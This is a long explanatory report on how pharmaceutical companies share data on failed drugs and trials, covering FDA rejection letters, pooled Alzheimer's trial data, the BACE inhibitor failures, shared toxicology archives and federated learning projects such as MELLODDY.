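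Kroetsch doubts that the loss would discourage many companies, because a pioneer keeps its patents, its exclusive rights to its data and its experience in making the drug. Kroetsch admits that there is little research on the question, but the argument is convincing for ordinary criticisms of a trial's design, which reveal more about the FDA's standards than about the company's science. The argument is harder to make for a company with the first drug of its kind, a case that a reader raised in reply to Good Science Project. If the FDA explains in the letter why it will or won't accept a new biological marker as evidence of benefit, competitors get an answer that the company may have needed years and a large trial to obtain.

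Much of the trial and error that Covington wants to protect is also done on patients. Kroetsch argues that if publishing a letter could prevent a badly designed trial, the people who would have volunteered for that trial have a claim to see the letter published. Small companies would benefit most, since large ones can already consult their own long correspondence with the FDA.

Publication could also make companies less frank with the regulator. A company often meets FDA staff before a large trial to discuss its plans. If it admits that its measure of success is weak, the staff can suggest a better one. If it keeps quiet because it fears its doubts will become public, it may learn that the measure was too weak only from a rejection letter after the trial. Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*, reports that Temkin told a conference in June that companies were already speaking less openly and worrying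 more about what the minutes of these meetings would contain.

This is one lawyer's impression, and Temkin's firm opposes the policy, but lawyers who advise companies on these meetings would be among the first to notice such a change. The FDA has published its letters but not the minutes, although Karst and Torrente predicted in 2015 that it would want to release the minutes next. Companies also have a strong reason to keep talking to the FDA, because they need its approval. If publication does harm these meetings, companies are therefore more likely to hold back awkward details than to refuse to meet, and that would be very hard to measure.

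A letter can also make a drug look worse than it is, since it contains the FDA's objections without the company's answers. Covington worries that investors might abandon a drug whose problems the company could have fixed. But investors seem to like the policy. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen told BioSpace in April that investors' response had been "unanimously positive" (*FDA posts new rejection letters days after confirming pause*).

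As a compromise, the petition suggests that the FDA show each company the letter before publication and give it time to object or go to court. The FDA already does this when someone requests confidential documents under the Freedom of Information Act. But Kroetsch points out that companies would fight hardest to remove the passages most useful to others. Dickos and Butler think the idea is reasonable but doubt Covington's claim that it would save the agency work.

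### Refusals and withdrawals in Europe

The European Medicines Agency already publishes its reasons routinely. When it refuses a drug, or a company withdraws its application, the agency usually publishes an assessment report or a set of questions and answers for the public. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) summarizes a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* in which Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and co-authors compared the European system with the FDA's.

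The FDA's letters are more detailed and show exactly what the regulator told the company, but some passages are blacked out. European reports present the evidence and the agency's reasoning as a continuous account, so outsiders can follow them more easily. Europe also publishes reports on withdrawn applications, whereas the FDA writes a complete response letter only when it finishes a review. A company that expects an FDA rejection can therefore withdraw first and leave no letter for rivals to read.

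Companies still apply for approval in Europe, which suggests that they can tolerate publication. But few can ignore so large a market, so the fact that they apply doesn't show that they are as frank with the European regulator as they would be in private.

Lenarczyk and co-authors want the FDA to commit to a deadline for publishing each letter and to set clear standards for what it removes. Where the deletions make a letter unreadable, the agency would add a short, neutral summary of why it did not approve the drug. They also want the FDA to adopt the European procedure for confidential passages, in which the company must justify each deletion it wants and the regulator has the final say. This would give companies the hearing that Covington asks for without letting them decide what rivals can read.

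Lenarczyk told Craven that deadlines and summaries depend mainly on staff and workflow, while going through old letters about drugs that never won approval would take more resources. For those letters, the paper proposes starting with a pilot limited to prominent applications for new drugs. A rival would probably find the most failures it had never heard of in old letters about abandoned drugs, and the owners of those drugs have the least to lose from publication.

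## Pooling data from failed Alzheimer's trials

Registry entries and rejection letters don't give rivals patient-level data, the records of individual trial participants. On June 11, 2010, a group of drug companies opened a shared database of such records, covering more than 4,000 people in 11 Alzheimer's trials. All 11 trials had failed, according to the Flinn Foundation's *C-Path consortium unveils online trove of Alzheimer's research data* (2010).

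The companies belonged to the Coalition Against Major Diseases, along with patient groups and research foundations. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit in Tucson, Arizona, ran the coalition with money from the FDA and a state science foundation. The coalition's launch statement, *Public Release of Alzheimer's Clinical Trial Data By Pharmaceutical Researchers*, called this the first database of combined trials that drug companies had openly shared.

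Companies kept finding that Alzheimer's drugs did no better than a placebo, and often couldn't tell whether the drug didn't work or the trial was flawed. Shirley Wang's *Drug Makers Share Data from Failed Alzheimer's Trials*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives the example of Pfizer's Dimebon. This old Russian cold medicine had looked promising in a small trial in Russia but had no effect in a larger international one, and nobody knew why.

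### From a company's files to a shared database

Before contributing a trial, a company signs an agreement that requires C-Path to hide which trial each record came from. C-Path therefore gives researchers only the combined data.

The company's scientists then convert their records to a common format, which is most of the work. Raymond Woosley, who led C-Path at the launch, told Patricia Dimond, a biotech consultant, that at first no one could even tell the patients' average age from the pooled records, because investigators had recorded their data in different ways. CDISC, a nonprofit that sets standards for clinical research data, helped the coalition write a standard for Alzheimer's trials. Woosley considered it the project's biggest accomplishment.

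A converted record gives the patient's age, sex, country, other medicines and side effects. It usually also shows whether the patient carries APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and how the patient scored on memory and thinking tests at each visit, down to individual questions. It leaves out anything that identifies the patient.

Consortium members can use the database freely, and outside researchers can apply for access. Lawrence Honig of Columbia University, an early applicant, told Psychiatric News that he had to certify that he would never try to identify a patient. Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, reported in its conference report *DC: Shared Pain Is Lessened* that by November 2010 more than 200 researchers had access and about 20 a week were applying.

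### How big the database is

C-Path's *Critical Path For Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Database* reports that the database covers 12,811 patients in 36 trials. Other published counts differ, partly because the database has grown. *Development of a unified clinical trial database for Alzheimer's disease* (2015) counted 6,500 patients in 24 trials.

C-Path's page also lists 42 data sets with 16,434 participants. Three of these are extension studies, which follow people from earlier trials, so some people appear twice. Without the extensions, the list has 13,884 participants in 39 data sets, so C-Path has probably added a few trials since it last updated its headline figure.

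Sivakumaran, Priest and colleagues (2025) reported the largest count in *Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease (CPAD) Consortium*, with 73 studies and more than 100,000 patient records as of November 2023. That count covers the consortium's whole repository, which presumably includes studies that outsiders can't apply to use.

Some companies seem not to have delivered all the data they promised. In November 2010 the database held nine trials. Novartis had promised a tenth and Pfizer was transferring an eleventh, so the launch figure probably included trials that had not yet arrived. Eli Lilly had also promised data on semagacestat, a drug that had just failed in phase III. C-Path's current list includes four Lilly data sets, but none from the semagacestat trials, and its only Novartis trials began years later. Marc Cantillon, who directed the coalition, said at the time that companies were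 "not always willing to give us datasets".

The list also includes successful drugs. Several of the trials tested donepezil or memantine, which doctors already prescribe for Alzheimer's.

### Mostly placebo patients

The database has few records of patients who took an experimental drug, and it does not give the exact names of the drugs. C-Path also says that it can't provide the trials' protocols or registry numbers, although the same page lists the trials by name and gives registry numbers for most of them. A researcher can see which trials contributed data but can't readily tell which trial a given patient was in.

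A company that wants to know whether blocking a certain enzyme has already failed will learn almost nothing from a database of placebo patients' records. Lilly's semagacestat, for example, blocked an enzyme called gamma-secretase, as did drugs that Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb had already dropped. Alzforum suggested that Lilly might have avoided spending millions of dollars on semagacestat, or designed the program differently, if it had been able to analyze its rivals' data. For that, Lilly would have needed the records of patients who took the rivals' drugs.

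These omissions also help explain why the companies agreed to share. Telling a rival about a dead end makes it a stronger competitor, but placebo records don't reveal the dead end. A company therefore loses little by sharing them, beyond the time it spends converting them. Such data are precompetitive, meaning that rivals agree to share them because none expects to sell them directly.

Sharing also benefited the companies. Dimond reports C-Path's estimate that collecting new data on 6,000 patients would have cost millions of dollars and taken more than six years. A Pfizer scientist said sharing could help companies recruit volunteers, since they could promise that the volunteers' effort would be useful even if the drug failed.

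### What placebo patients reveal

Records of patients given a placebo show how fast Alzheimer's progresses without a new drug. A company needs this to decide how many patients to enroll, and a rival needs it to judge whether a failed trial gave a negative result or only a null one.

Alzheimer's researchers often measure memory and thinking on the ADAS-Cog, a 70-point scale on which higher scores are worse. Suppose placebo patients worsen by an average of 6 points in 18 months, and a drug would slow this by a quarter, saving 1.5 points. If the standard deviation between patients is 9 points, a trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate needs:

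patients per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)² = 15.7 × (9 / 1.5)² ≈ 565

Now suppose a third of the patients don't decline at all. The average decline is then 4 points, and the drug prevents only 1 of those points. A trial with 565 patients per group has 46% power, and the company would have needed about 1,270 per group. A failure would then be much weaker evidence against the idea behind the drug than the company thought.

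Woosley said the pooled data revealed this kind of problem, with some patients not progressing, some progressing slowly and others rapidly. He even said that no drug could have looked effective in these trials, because so many patients never got worse. That is too strong, since a drug can improve symptoms even in stable patients. But a single company would have had trouble seeing the pattern in its own placebo group. Alzforum notes that companies sometimes blame a failed trial on a placebo group that declined too little, and that one trial's placebo group is often too small to show whether this is true.

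### A tool for simulating trials

The coalition used the database to build a model of how Alzheimer's progresses. It also used data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of volunteers, and the published results of older drug trials with nearly 20,000 patients. C-Path's *Critical Path for Alzheimer's Disease* explains that the model covers the decline in ADAS-Cog scores, the placebo effect, the effects of drugs and the patient dropout rate.

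To test a design, a company describes the patients it plans to enroll, the length of the trial and the benefit it expects from its drug. The software then generates artificial patients and simulates the trial many times. If 600 of 1,000 simulated trials detect the benefit, the design has 60% power. The company can make the trial longer, or enroll patients at a different stage of the disease, and run the simulation again.

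The FDA has designated the tool "fit-for-purpose" for planning trials in mild to moderate Alzheimer's. *Considerations for Regulatory Reusability of Dynamic Tools in the New Drug Development* counts only four tools with this status. The FDA also commented that disease models should not stay fixed, which makes sense because the patients in trials change over time. The designation covers planning, so a company still has to run the trial. Regulators at the coalition's 2010 meeting generally preferred real placebo groups to simulated ones.

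The coalition consulted the European Medicines Agency throughout. According to *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines*, the agency accepted another product of the coalition's work, using brain scans to select trial patients. The scans measure the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and help identify people with memory loss who are likely to develop dementia.

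There is little published evidence that companies have used the simulation tool to make decisions, such as canceling or redesigning a trial, though they may well do so privately. *Exploring the feasibility of using real-world data* mentions a study in which Klaus Romero, now C-Path's chief executive, and colleagues simulated several ways of comparing donepezil with a placebo. But this was more of a demonstration, because Romero helped build the model and donepezil was already on the market.

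The first tool also became less relevant as companies moved their trials to earlier stages of the disease. C-Path has since built a second one for patients who do not yet have dementia.

### Other shared Alzheimer's data

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which also supplied data for the model, looks for measurable signs of the disease, such as changes in brain scans or spinal fluid. The NIH and private partners fund it. It shares scans, test scores, genetic data and data from biological samples. *Mapping of Alzheimer's disease related data elements* credits the initiative's data with more than 2,100 publications. But the initiative follows people without giving them experimental drugs, so it has no drug failures to report.

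The Accelerating Medicines Partnership, another joint effort of the NIH, companies and nonprofits, mainly shares molecular data from brain tissue and other samples to help find new drug targets. The Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative provides an online workspace where researchers can find and combine data sets from many owners. The workspace can make a failed trial's data easier to find and analyze, but only if the trial's owner has agreed to share the data.

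The A4 trial is the closest to a fully disclosed failure. It tested Lilly's drug solanezumab in 1,169 people who had signs of Alzheimer's in their brains but no symptoms, and in 2023 the researchers reported that the drug had not slowed their decline. Lilly helped pay for the trial, but so did the NIH, which expects researchers to share data from studies it funds.

In December 2018, while the trial was still running, the researchers released the data they had collected before treatment began. Other researchers couldn't tell from these data whether the drug worked, but they could use them to plan trials in similar people. In July 2024 the team released the full data, which outsiders can use to reproduce the main results.

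By May 2024 researchers and members of the public had submitted 1,506 requests for the first release, and 49 published papers had acknowledged the study, according to *Maximizing the Utility of Alzheimer's Disease Trial Data* (2024). A year later requests had reached 1,907, though only 179 of the approved applicants had downloaded any brain scans. The full data drew 397 requests in the ten months after their release. Most of the best-known papers use the first release, so they are about the disease and how to detect it rather than why solanezumab failed.

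### Five companies' drugs against one enzyme

The BACE inhibitors are an example of what the C-Path database would have missed. BACE1 is an enzyme that helps produce amyloid beta, a protein fragment that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. By 2016 five companies or partnerships were testing drugs that block it, according to a table in *Stepping closer to treating Alzheimer's disease patients with BACE1 inhibitor drugs*. All five efforts failed, and in most cases patients on the drug were eventually found to have slightly worse memory or thinking than patients on placebo.

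| Drug and developers | When they stopped the main trials | Main reason they gave | First public report of worse cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verubecestat (Merck) | February 2017 and early 2018 | Little chance of benefit | October 2018 |
| Atabecestat (Janssen) | May 17, 2018 | Liver toxicity | October 2018 |
| Lanabecestat (AstraZeneca, Lilly) | June 12, 2018 | Little chance of benefit | December 2019 (hints only) |
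| Umibecestat (Novartis, Amgen) | July 11, 2019 | Worse cognition | July 11, 2019 |
| Elenbecestat (Eisai, Biogen) | September 13, 2019 | Risks outweighed benefits | December 2019 (not statistically significant) |

Merck was the first to fail, with its EPOCH trial of verubecestat in 1,958 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's. BioCentury's *Merck's verubecestat reduces beta amyloid levels but fails to improve cognition, function* (2018) reports that an outside committee found "virtually no chance" of a positive result, and Merck stopped the trial in February 2017.

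Merck presented the data that November. The drug had lowered amyloid production by 70% or more but had not helped patients. Patients taking it had lost slightly more volume in the hippocampus than those on placebo. Michael Egan of Merck told The Hospitalist that if brain damage had caused this shrinkage, one would expect cognition to worsen, which Merck had not seen. He also warned that any BACE inhibitor might have similar side effects.

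Early in 2018 Merck stopped a second trial, APECS, in people at an earlier stage of the disease. At a conference in Barcelona that October, Merck reported that patients on verubecestat in the trial had scored worse than those on placebo. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it appeared at the first test, according to Dementia Researcher's *Bump in the Road or Disaster?*. BioWorld reported that at the same session Janssen presented data on atabecestat, and Lilly presented data on a sixth BACE inhibitor, which it had been developing alone. Patients on all three drugs had more psychiatric side effects.

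Umibecestat and elenbecestat were still in large trials. In March 2019, elenbecestat's safety board considered whether the drug might be harming cognition and recommended continuing the trials, according to Eisai's *Data Safety Monitoring Board Recommends Continuation of Phase III Clinical Studies* (2019). In April, a medical journal published the detailed findings on verubecestat and atabecestat. In May, a publicly funded group of researchers chose elenbecestat for new prevention trials.

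The umibecestat trials enrolled people who had no symptoms but a high genetic risk of Alzheimer's. In July Amgen (2019) announced that a planned review had found worse scores on some cognitive measures, and the partners stopped giving the drug. Biogen (2019) and Eisai ended the elenbecestat trials two months later.

### Why the last two companies kept going

Novartis kept testing BACE inhibitors for more than eight months after the Barcelona conference, and Eisai for more than ten. This fits Krieger's data, in which most companies kept going after a rival failed with the same target in the same disease. All four of Merck's rivals were still testing BACE inhibitors a year after Merck stopped EPOCH.

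The companies could argue that verubecestat was simply a bad molecule, because it blocks a related enzyme, BACE2, even more strongly than BACE1. Eisai had compared the competing drugs and reported that its own was about 3.5 times as strong against BACE1 as against BACE2, according to Alzforum's *BACE Inhibitors*, a report from a spring 2019 conference. Umibecestat was about three times as strong against BACE1 as against BACE2.

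The companies found another reason for hope at the same conference, where full results for lanabecestat showed no benefit but also no clear cognitive harm. The placebo patients in its larger trial had declined as expected, so researchers could be fairly sure that the drug didn't work, rather than that the trial had been unable to detect a benefit. Optimists concluded that not all BACE inhibitors caused cognitive harm.

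The umibecestat result undermined the argument about BACE2. When the trials stopped, a researcher quoted in Alzforum's *Cognitive Decline Trips Up API Trials of BACE Inhibitor* said the argument no longer seemed valid, unless a drug needed to be even more selective. So part of the umibecestat program was useful replication, because it showed that a more selective molecule probably wouldn't avoid the harm.

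### What earlier sharing could have changed

Earlier sharing would have made little difference to the decisions by Janssen, AstraZeneca and Lilly to stop. They ended their main trials for other reasons, months before anyone publicly reported worse cognition. They might have stopped sooner if they had seen all of Merck's EPOCH data in early 2017, but they had carried on even though they already knew that Merck's drug had failed to help patients.

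The umibecestat volunteers probably had the most to gain, because they were healthy when they joined. Merck stopped APECS in early 2018 and reported the cognitive harm about eight months later. It needed some of that time to collect and check the data. But if it had sent preliminary figures to its rivals' safety boards that spring, Novartis could have warned its volunteers earlier and perhaps paused enrollment.

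Merck might have found a warning even earlier. *Further analyses of the safety of verubecestat*, a later paper on EPOCH, reports slightly worse cognition at week 13 that had disappeared by week 78. Merck had this sign of the problem in its own data when it stopped the trial in February 2017, 20 months before the Barcelona conference. But such a small early decline would have been much easier to find if Merck had already known where to look. The main comparison was at week 78, by which time every group had worsened by about 8 points on the ADAS-Cog.

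A rival with similar data might have known which results to check. *Long-term safety and tolerability of atabecestat (JNJ-54861911), an oral BACE1 inhibitor* describes a smaller Janssen trial in which patients on two of the doses tended to score worse, but not significantly. With only its own data, Janssen could reasonably have attributed this to chance. Together with Merck's week-13 data, it would have looked more suspicious.

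Pooling data can make a drug's harm much easier to detect. Suppose three companies each test a drug with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo, and each drug worsens memory by a quarter of a standard deviation. Each company alone has only a 42% chance of finding a significant difference. If they combine their data, the chance rises to about 86%. This works only if they share data from treated patients and use similar tests at similar times. It also assumes that the drugs do the same harm, which the companies did not know.

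Even then, the combined data might not have persuaded everyone to stop. Eisai had six-month data on about 1,700 patients and saw no early cognitive harm from elenbecestat. A safety board that saw those data could reasonably have let the trials continue, even with full access to Merck's records. At two years, patients on elenbecestat did score worse, but only about 20 patients in each group had been in the trial that long. A comparison with so few patients had about a 16% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

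Sharing might instead have led companies to test lower doses. Merck's modeling suggested that cutting amyloid production by 27% with verubecestat would stop deposits from growing, and Lilly's internal modeling put the figure at about 25%. But every company had tested doses that cut production by at least half. If the companies had compared their estimates in 2017, at least one might have added a low-dose group. Nobody knew whether a low dose would spare memory, but a trial could have begun to test this before every program ended.

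Earlier warnings would also have done less to prevent lasting harm if the drugs' effects were temporary. Janssen reported that patients whose cognition had worsened on atabecestat recovered within three months of stopping. In December 2019, researchers did not know whether patients on umibecestat also recovered, and were still debating whether the brain shrinkage in some trials reflected lasting damage.

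By then the companies were sharing their data with one another. Alzforum's *Picking Through the Rubble, Field Tries to Salvage BACE Inhibitors* quotes Maria Carrillo of the Alzheimer's Association, who called this degree of collaboration unprecedented. Companies had already presented a good deal in public while some rivals were still running trials, but the closer cooperation came after all five had stopped their trials and had much less to lose.

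Novartis has since contributed data from both umibecestat trials to C-Path, with 1,368 participants in all. C-Path's public list includes no BACE trials from the other four programs.

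## Sharing earlier failures: toxicology data, joint models and joint trials

The BACE inhibitors reached patients, so news of their failure eventually came out, but most failed compounds never get that far. Companies sometimes publish a short summary of the animal studies for a drug that reaches the market. Most other studies stay in company archives, where even their owners can have trouble finding them, according to *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*.

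Competing drug developers have tried to share this early knowledge by pooling old animal studies and jointly training computer models. Under a bolder plan, which never went ahead as intended, they would have tested new ideas in joint trials and made the results public.

### Old animal studies in a neutral archive

The eTOX project, which began in January 2010, aimed to collect animal safety studies from drug companies' archives and use them to predict which new molecules would be toxic. Thirteen companies contributed, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, Novartis and Pfizer. The project was part of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry, and had a budget of €18.7 million over seven years.

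*Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) explains why companies rarely publish such studies. A company that drops a compound may still be working on related ones and does not want competitors to see the chemistry. Journals also have little interest in routine toxicology reports.

The companies therefore gave their data to Lhasa Limited, a British nonprofit that acted as an "honest broker". Each company searched its archives for reports, most of which were on paper or scanned, and had its lawyers clear them. Staff then copied out the results by hand. A typical record shows how many animals at each dose had damage to each organ, and whether the original scientists attributed the damage to the drug. It also covers the untreated control animals.

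Each company decided who could see its data.

| Level | Who could see the data |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone |
| Non-confidential shared | Everyone in the project |
| Confidential shared | The owner, Lhasa, and model builders who signed a secrecy agreement with the owner |
| In-house | The owner only, who could use the data to check the project's models |

A company could also share a study but withhold the compound's structure. In the April 2014 release, the data open to everyone in the project covered 1,214 compounds, and 477 of them (39%) had no structure attached.

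A toxicology result is much more useful to a rival if it includes the molecule's structure. Suppose a chemist wants to develop a molecule and finds that a similar one damaged rats' livers in a four-week study. The chemist can choose a different molecule, or test for liver damage before spending more money. Toxicologists call this use of data from similar molecules read-across. Without the structure, the chemist learns only that some molecule damaged rats' livers, which helps little because the liver was the organ that drugs damaged most often.

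Even a complete record does not show that a compound failed. The database includes drugs that reached the market and compounds that companies dropped for reasons unrelated to safety. Of the compounds with data on tissue damage, 61% had caused some. Toxicologists give animals high doses, so some damage is normal even for a useful drug.

By the time it ended, eTOX had collected 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds, according to *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021). Even if the whole budget had gone into the database, each study would have cost about €2,300 to include, surely far less than repeating it.

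### What happened after the eTOX money ran out

The funding for eTOX was due to end in December 2016. The Innovative Medicines Initiative then paid for a successor, eTRANSAFE, which took over 6,500 of the studies, or about four fifths. Most of the collection therefore survived by moving into another project with public funding.

eTRANSAFE set out to compare harm in animals with side effects in people, again with Lhasa as the broker for the animal data. Companies contributed data faster than they had to eTOX. But halfway through the project, their legal restrictions kept 91% of the new animal data from the other partners. A company could be generous to the archive and still tell its rivals almost nothing.

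To get around this, the project's organizers proposed "partial sharing", in which a company would release a study's results but not the compound's structure, its biological target, the disease or the company's name. Researchers could still use data from the control animals to learn what is normal, much as they use data from placebo patients in the Alzheimer's database. They could also study how often a type of damage occurs in different species.

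Pognan and colleagues suggest that a researcher who sees a rare finding in one of these studies could ask the study's owner for more details in confidence. The answer could give a rival company the information it most needs, but the request would also reveal something about that company's own drug. For example, a company that asks about an unusual kind of kidney damage has probably just seen it.

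They also expect companies to release more as their data become less sensitive, and argue for archiving the data now and changing who has access later. That is sensible, because the people who know where an old study is, and what its abbreviations mean, may have left by the time the owner is willing to share it. But a rival gains much less from learning about a failure ten years later.

eTRANSAFE eventually shared more than 10,000 studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, a paper from late 2025. That number probably includes the studies from eTOX. The paper also describes a way for companies to build joint models without showing each other the data behind them.

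### Ten companies train a model together

Federated learning trains one model on data from several owners while each owner keeps its data on its own computers. From 2019 to 2022, ten large drug companies used it in a project called MELLODDY. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project worked.

The companies used results from assays, which are laboratory tests of what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks a particular enzyme. Together they had about 20 million compounds and more than 40,000 assays, but they had tested far less than 1% of the possible pairs of compound and assay. A model can predict some of the missing results, which helps chemists decide which molecules to make. It has to be trained on inactive molecules as well as active ones to learn what distinguishes them.

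The MELLODDY model had two parts. The "trunk" converted a molecule's structure into numbers useful for predicting its behavior. The "head" used those numbers to predict the results of particular assays. All ten companies trained the trunk together, but each kept its own head private.

A training round had four steps:

1. Each company took a batch of its molecules, encoded as lists of structural features. Its computers predicted how the molecules had behaved in its assays and compared the predictions with the real results.
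2. The computers calculated how to adjust each number in the model to reduce the errors. If the model had wrongly predicted that an inactive molecule would block an enzyme, for example, the adjustments made it less likely to predict this for similar molecules.
3. The company adjusted its private head itself. It disguised its adjustments to the trunk by adding random numbers, called masks, and sent the disguised adjustments to a central server.
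4. The server added up the adjustments from all ten companies and sent back the total. Each company removed the remaining mask and updated its copy of the trunk.

The companies then repeated this with the next batch. A training run usually went through all the data about 20 times.

The masks let the server calculate the right total without seeing any company's contribution. Suppose three companies, A, B and C, want to adjust one number in the trunk by 0.2, −0.5 and 0.6. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one company adds and the other subtracts. A and B choose 7, A and C choose 4, and B and C choose 3. All three also add 10, which the server does not know.

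| Company | Real adjustment | Masks | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +7 +4 +10 | 21.2 |
| B | −0.5 | −7 +3 +10 | 5.5 |
| C | 0.6 | −4 −3 +10 | 3.6 |
| Total | 0.3 | +30 | 30.3 |

The server sees a total of 30.3. The companies subtract 30 and get 0.3, which is the correct sum of their adjustments.

Because the heads stay private, a company can't use the model to find out whether a competitor's molecule failed. It can only get better predictions for its own assays. If a competitor has tested thousands of molecules similar to the company's, the trunk will probably represent that kind of chemistry better. The company may then avoid making some molecules that would not work, without ever knowing that it avoided repeating a competitor's failure.

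### How much the companies gained

All ten companies got better models than they could have trained alone. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the joint models were typically 4% better at sorting active molecules from inactive ones and 2% better at predicting the strength of an effect.

Each percentage is the share of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one that the joint model closed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that the companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 at sorting molecules, where 1 is perfect. A 4% gain would raise a score of 0.70 to only 0.712. The companies' models explained 30–40% of the variation in strength of effect, and a 2% gain would raise 35% to about 36.3%.

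The joint models could also make confident predictions for more kinds of molecules. Oldenhof and colleagues report a gain of 10%, and the 2026 review reports 12%. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a chemist who took part in early discussions of the project, gives 5.5%. The figures are compatible if the first two again measure how much of the gap to a perfect model was closed, and if the companies' own models were already confident about roughly half of all molecules. The gap would then be about 50 percentage points, and closing 11% of it would add 5.5 points.

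For a company with a million molecules to choose from, that means confident predictions for another 55,000. The blog post's author regrets that most of these are predictions of inactivity. Such predictions are useful to a company that wants to avoid failures, since it need not make or test those molecules. But most molecules are inactive in most assays, so many of the predictions would only confirm what a chemist would have guessed.

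*MELLODDY* (2022), the paper on the project's results, reports much larger gains for assays of safety and of how the body absorbs and clears a molecule. This makes sense because every company must test for these, while each has its own list of enzymes and other targets. Adding more data kept helping, but by less and less.

The computing cost about $1.2 million in the final year, which is cheap for drug development. However, no published figure shows how many failed experiments the companies avoided.

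The gains were also unequal. Andrew Buchanan, who used to work at AstraZeneca, says in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) that companies that contributed a lot of data gained little, while those that contributed little gained more. A company with a large archive can already train a good model, so it has the least to learn. In principle the others could pay it for its data, but the masks that protect the data also make it hard to calculate how much it helped.

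### What a model can leak

A model can reveal something about its training data. If a company has designed a molecule and wants to know whether a rival has already made it, the company can check whether the model behaves as if the molecule were in that data. Computer scientists call this a membership inference attack. It can confirm a guess about a molecule, but it does not produce the structure of an unknown one.

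Such an attack was more than 90% accurate when researchers tried it on the adjustments from a single MELLODDY company. The companies therefore used masks, so that an attacker would see only the total. The attacker may still discover that some company in the group tested the molecule, but not which one. If one company dropped out, though, an attacker could compare the totals before and after and work out which molecules that company had contributed. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest dealing with this by contract, for example by letting companies join or leave only in groups.

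The companies also considered adding enough random noise to the model to guarantee that nobody could extract individual molecules, but the noise made the predictions unacceptably worse. In their risk analysis, they assumed that partners might be curious about each other's data but would not tamper with the training. This assumption was reasonable for a small group of well-known companies that had audited the software and wanted a good model.

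An ordinary model can reveal which molecules it was trained on, even if an attacker sees only its predictions. In *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024) attacked models that companies might publish or offer online. One was trained on 859 molecules to predict whether a drug can enter the brain. When set strictly enough to produce no false positives, the attack identified 23 of the 859, compared with about 2 by chance. Combining it with a second attack raised the number to 53. Models trained on tens of thousands of molecules leaked a much smaller share.

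The attacks worked best on molecules with rare results, which made up 21 of the 23 molecules identified. In a search for molecules that bind to a protein, the rare results are the successes, so the model is more likely to expose a company's promising molecules than its failures. In a test for heart toxicity, the rare results are the dangerous molecules, which a company may be just as reluctant to reveal. Krüger and colleagues did not test federated models, where masks and private heads make such attacks harder.

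### The successors to MELLODDY

In September 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, which lets small biotech companies use models trained on Lilly's research. *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Lilly valued the data behind the first models at more than $1 billion. A biotech company runs the models on its own computers and sends back only adjustments to them, which Lilly uses to improve the models. According to Drug Discovery News, TuneLab started with 18 models, free to the companies Lilly selected.

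More than 600 companies applied, and Lilly had accepted only about 50 by April 2026. Lilly interviews applicants to check the quality of their science, partly to avoid the imbalance Buchanan described. It also has less to fear from a small biotech than from another company its own size. The biotech benefits from Lilly's past failures because the models learned from them, but it can't look up what Lilly tried.

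Other companies have used federated learning to predict how a drug molecule fits into a protein. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly trained OpenFold3, a public model for predicting protein structures, on 20,167 structures from their own research. Apheris, which ran the project, says on its page *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* that the work took less than ten weeks.

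The companies tested the joint model on 1,056 structures they had held back. Apheris reports that the share of drug molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and that the joint model beat every public model in the comparison. It also did better than models that individual companies had trained only on their own data. Apheris sells the software, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the gains are large.

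Working together still took a lot of coordination. The companies had to agree on common data formats and on which structures to hold back, without seeing each other's data. They also had to train at the same time, because each round could finish only when the slowest company had sent its adjustments. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* calculates that if one company were 24 seconds late in each round, it would delay all five by more than 40 minutes over 100 rounds.

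This project shared very little about failures. A structure of a drug bound to a protein exists only if the drug did bind, so molecules that didn't bind are missing from the data. A follow-up called AISB Bind, with AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, may share more about failures, because it will also use results from large screens, in which most molecules are normally inactive.

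The finished models belong to the companies that took part, so outsiders don't benefit even indirectly from their failures. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that it might be better for companies to generate new data together and make them public than to pursue more complicated federated learning.

### One open trial instead of several secret ones

Better predictions help a company choose a molecule, but they can't show whether blocking a particular enzyme will help patients, which usually becomes clear only in phase II trials.

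Around 2011, Stephen Friend of the nonprofit Sage Bionetworks and Aled Edwards and Chas Bountra of the Structural Genomics Consortium, a public–private research group, proposed a way for companies to find out together. They called it Arch2POCM, from "archipelago to proof of clinical mechanism". The archipelago was the network of university and company laboratories that would do the work.

Companies and public funders would choose biological targets that nobody had tested in patients, including some that seemed too risky for one company to pursue alone. The network would develop molecules against them and take the best of these through phase II trials. Nobody would patent the molecules, and all the results would be public.

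If the trial failed, every company interested in the target could see why and decide whether to stop. If it succeeded, companies could compete to develop their own patented drugs against the target. A company could also take the unpatented molecule to market and rely on data exclusivity, a period in which competitors can't use its trial data to get their own versions approved.

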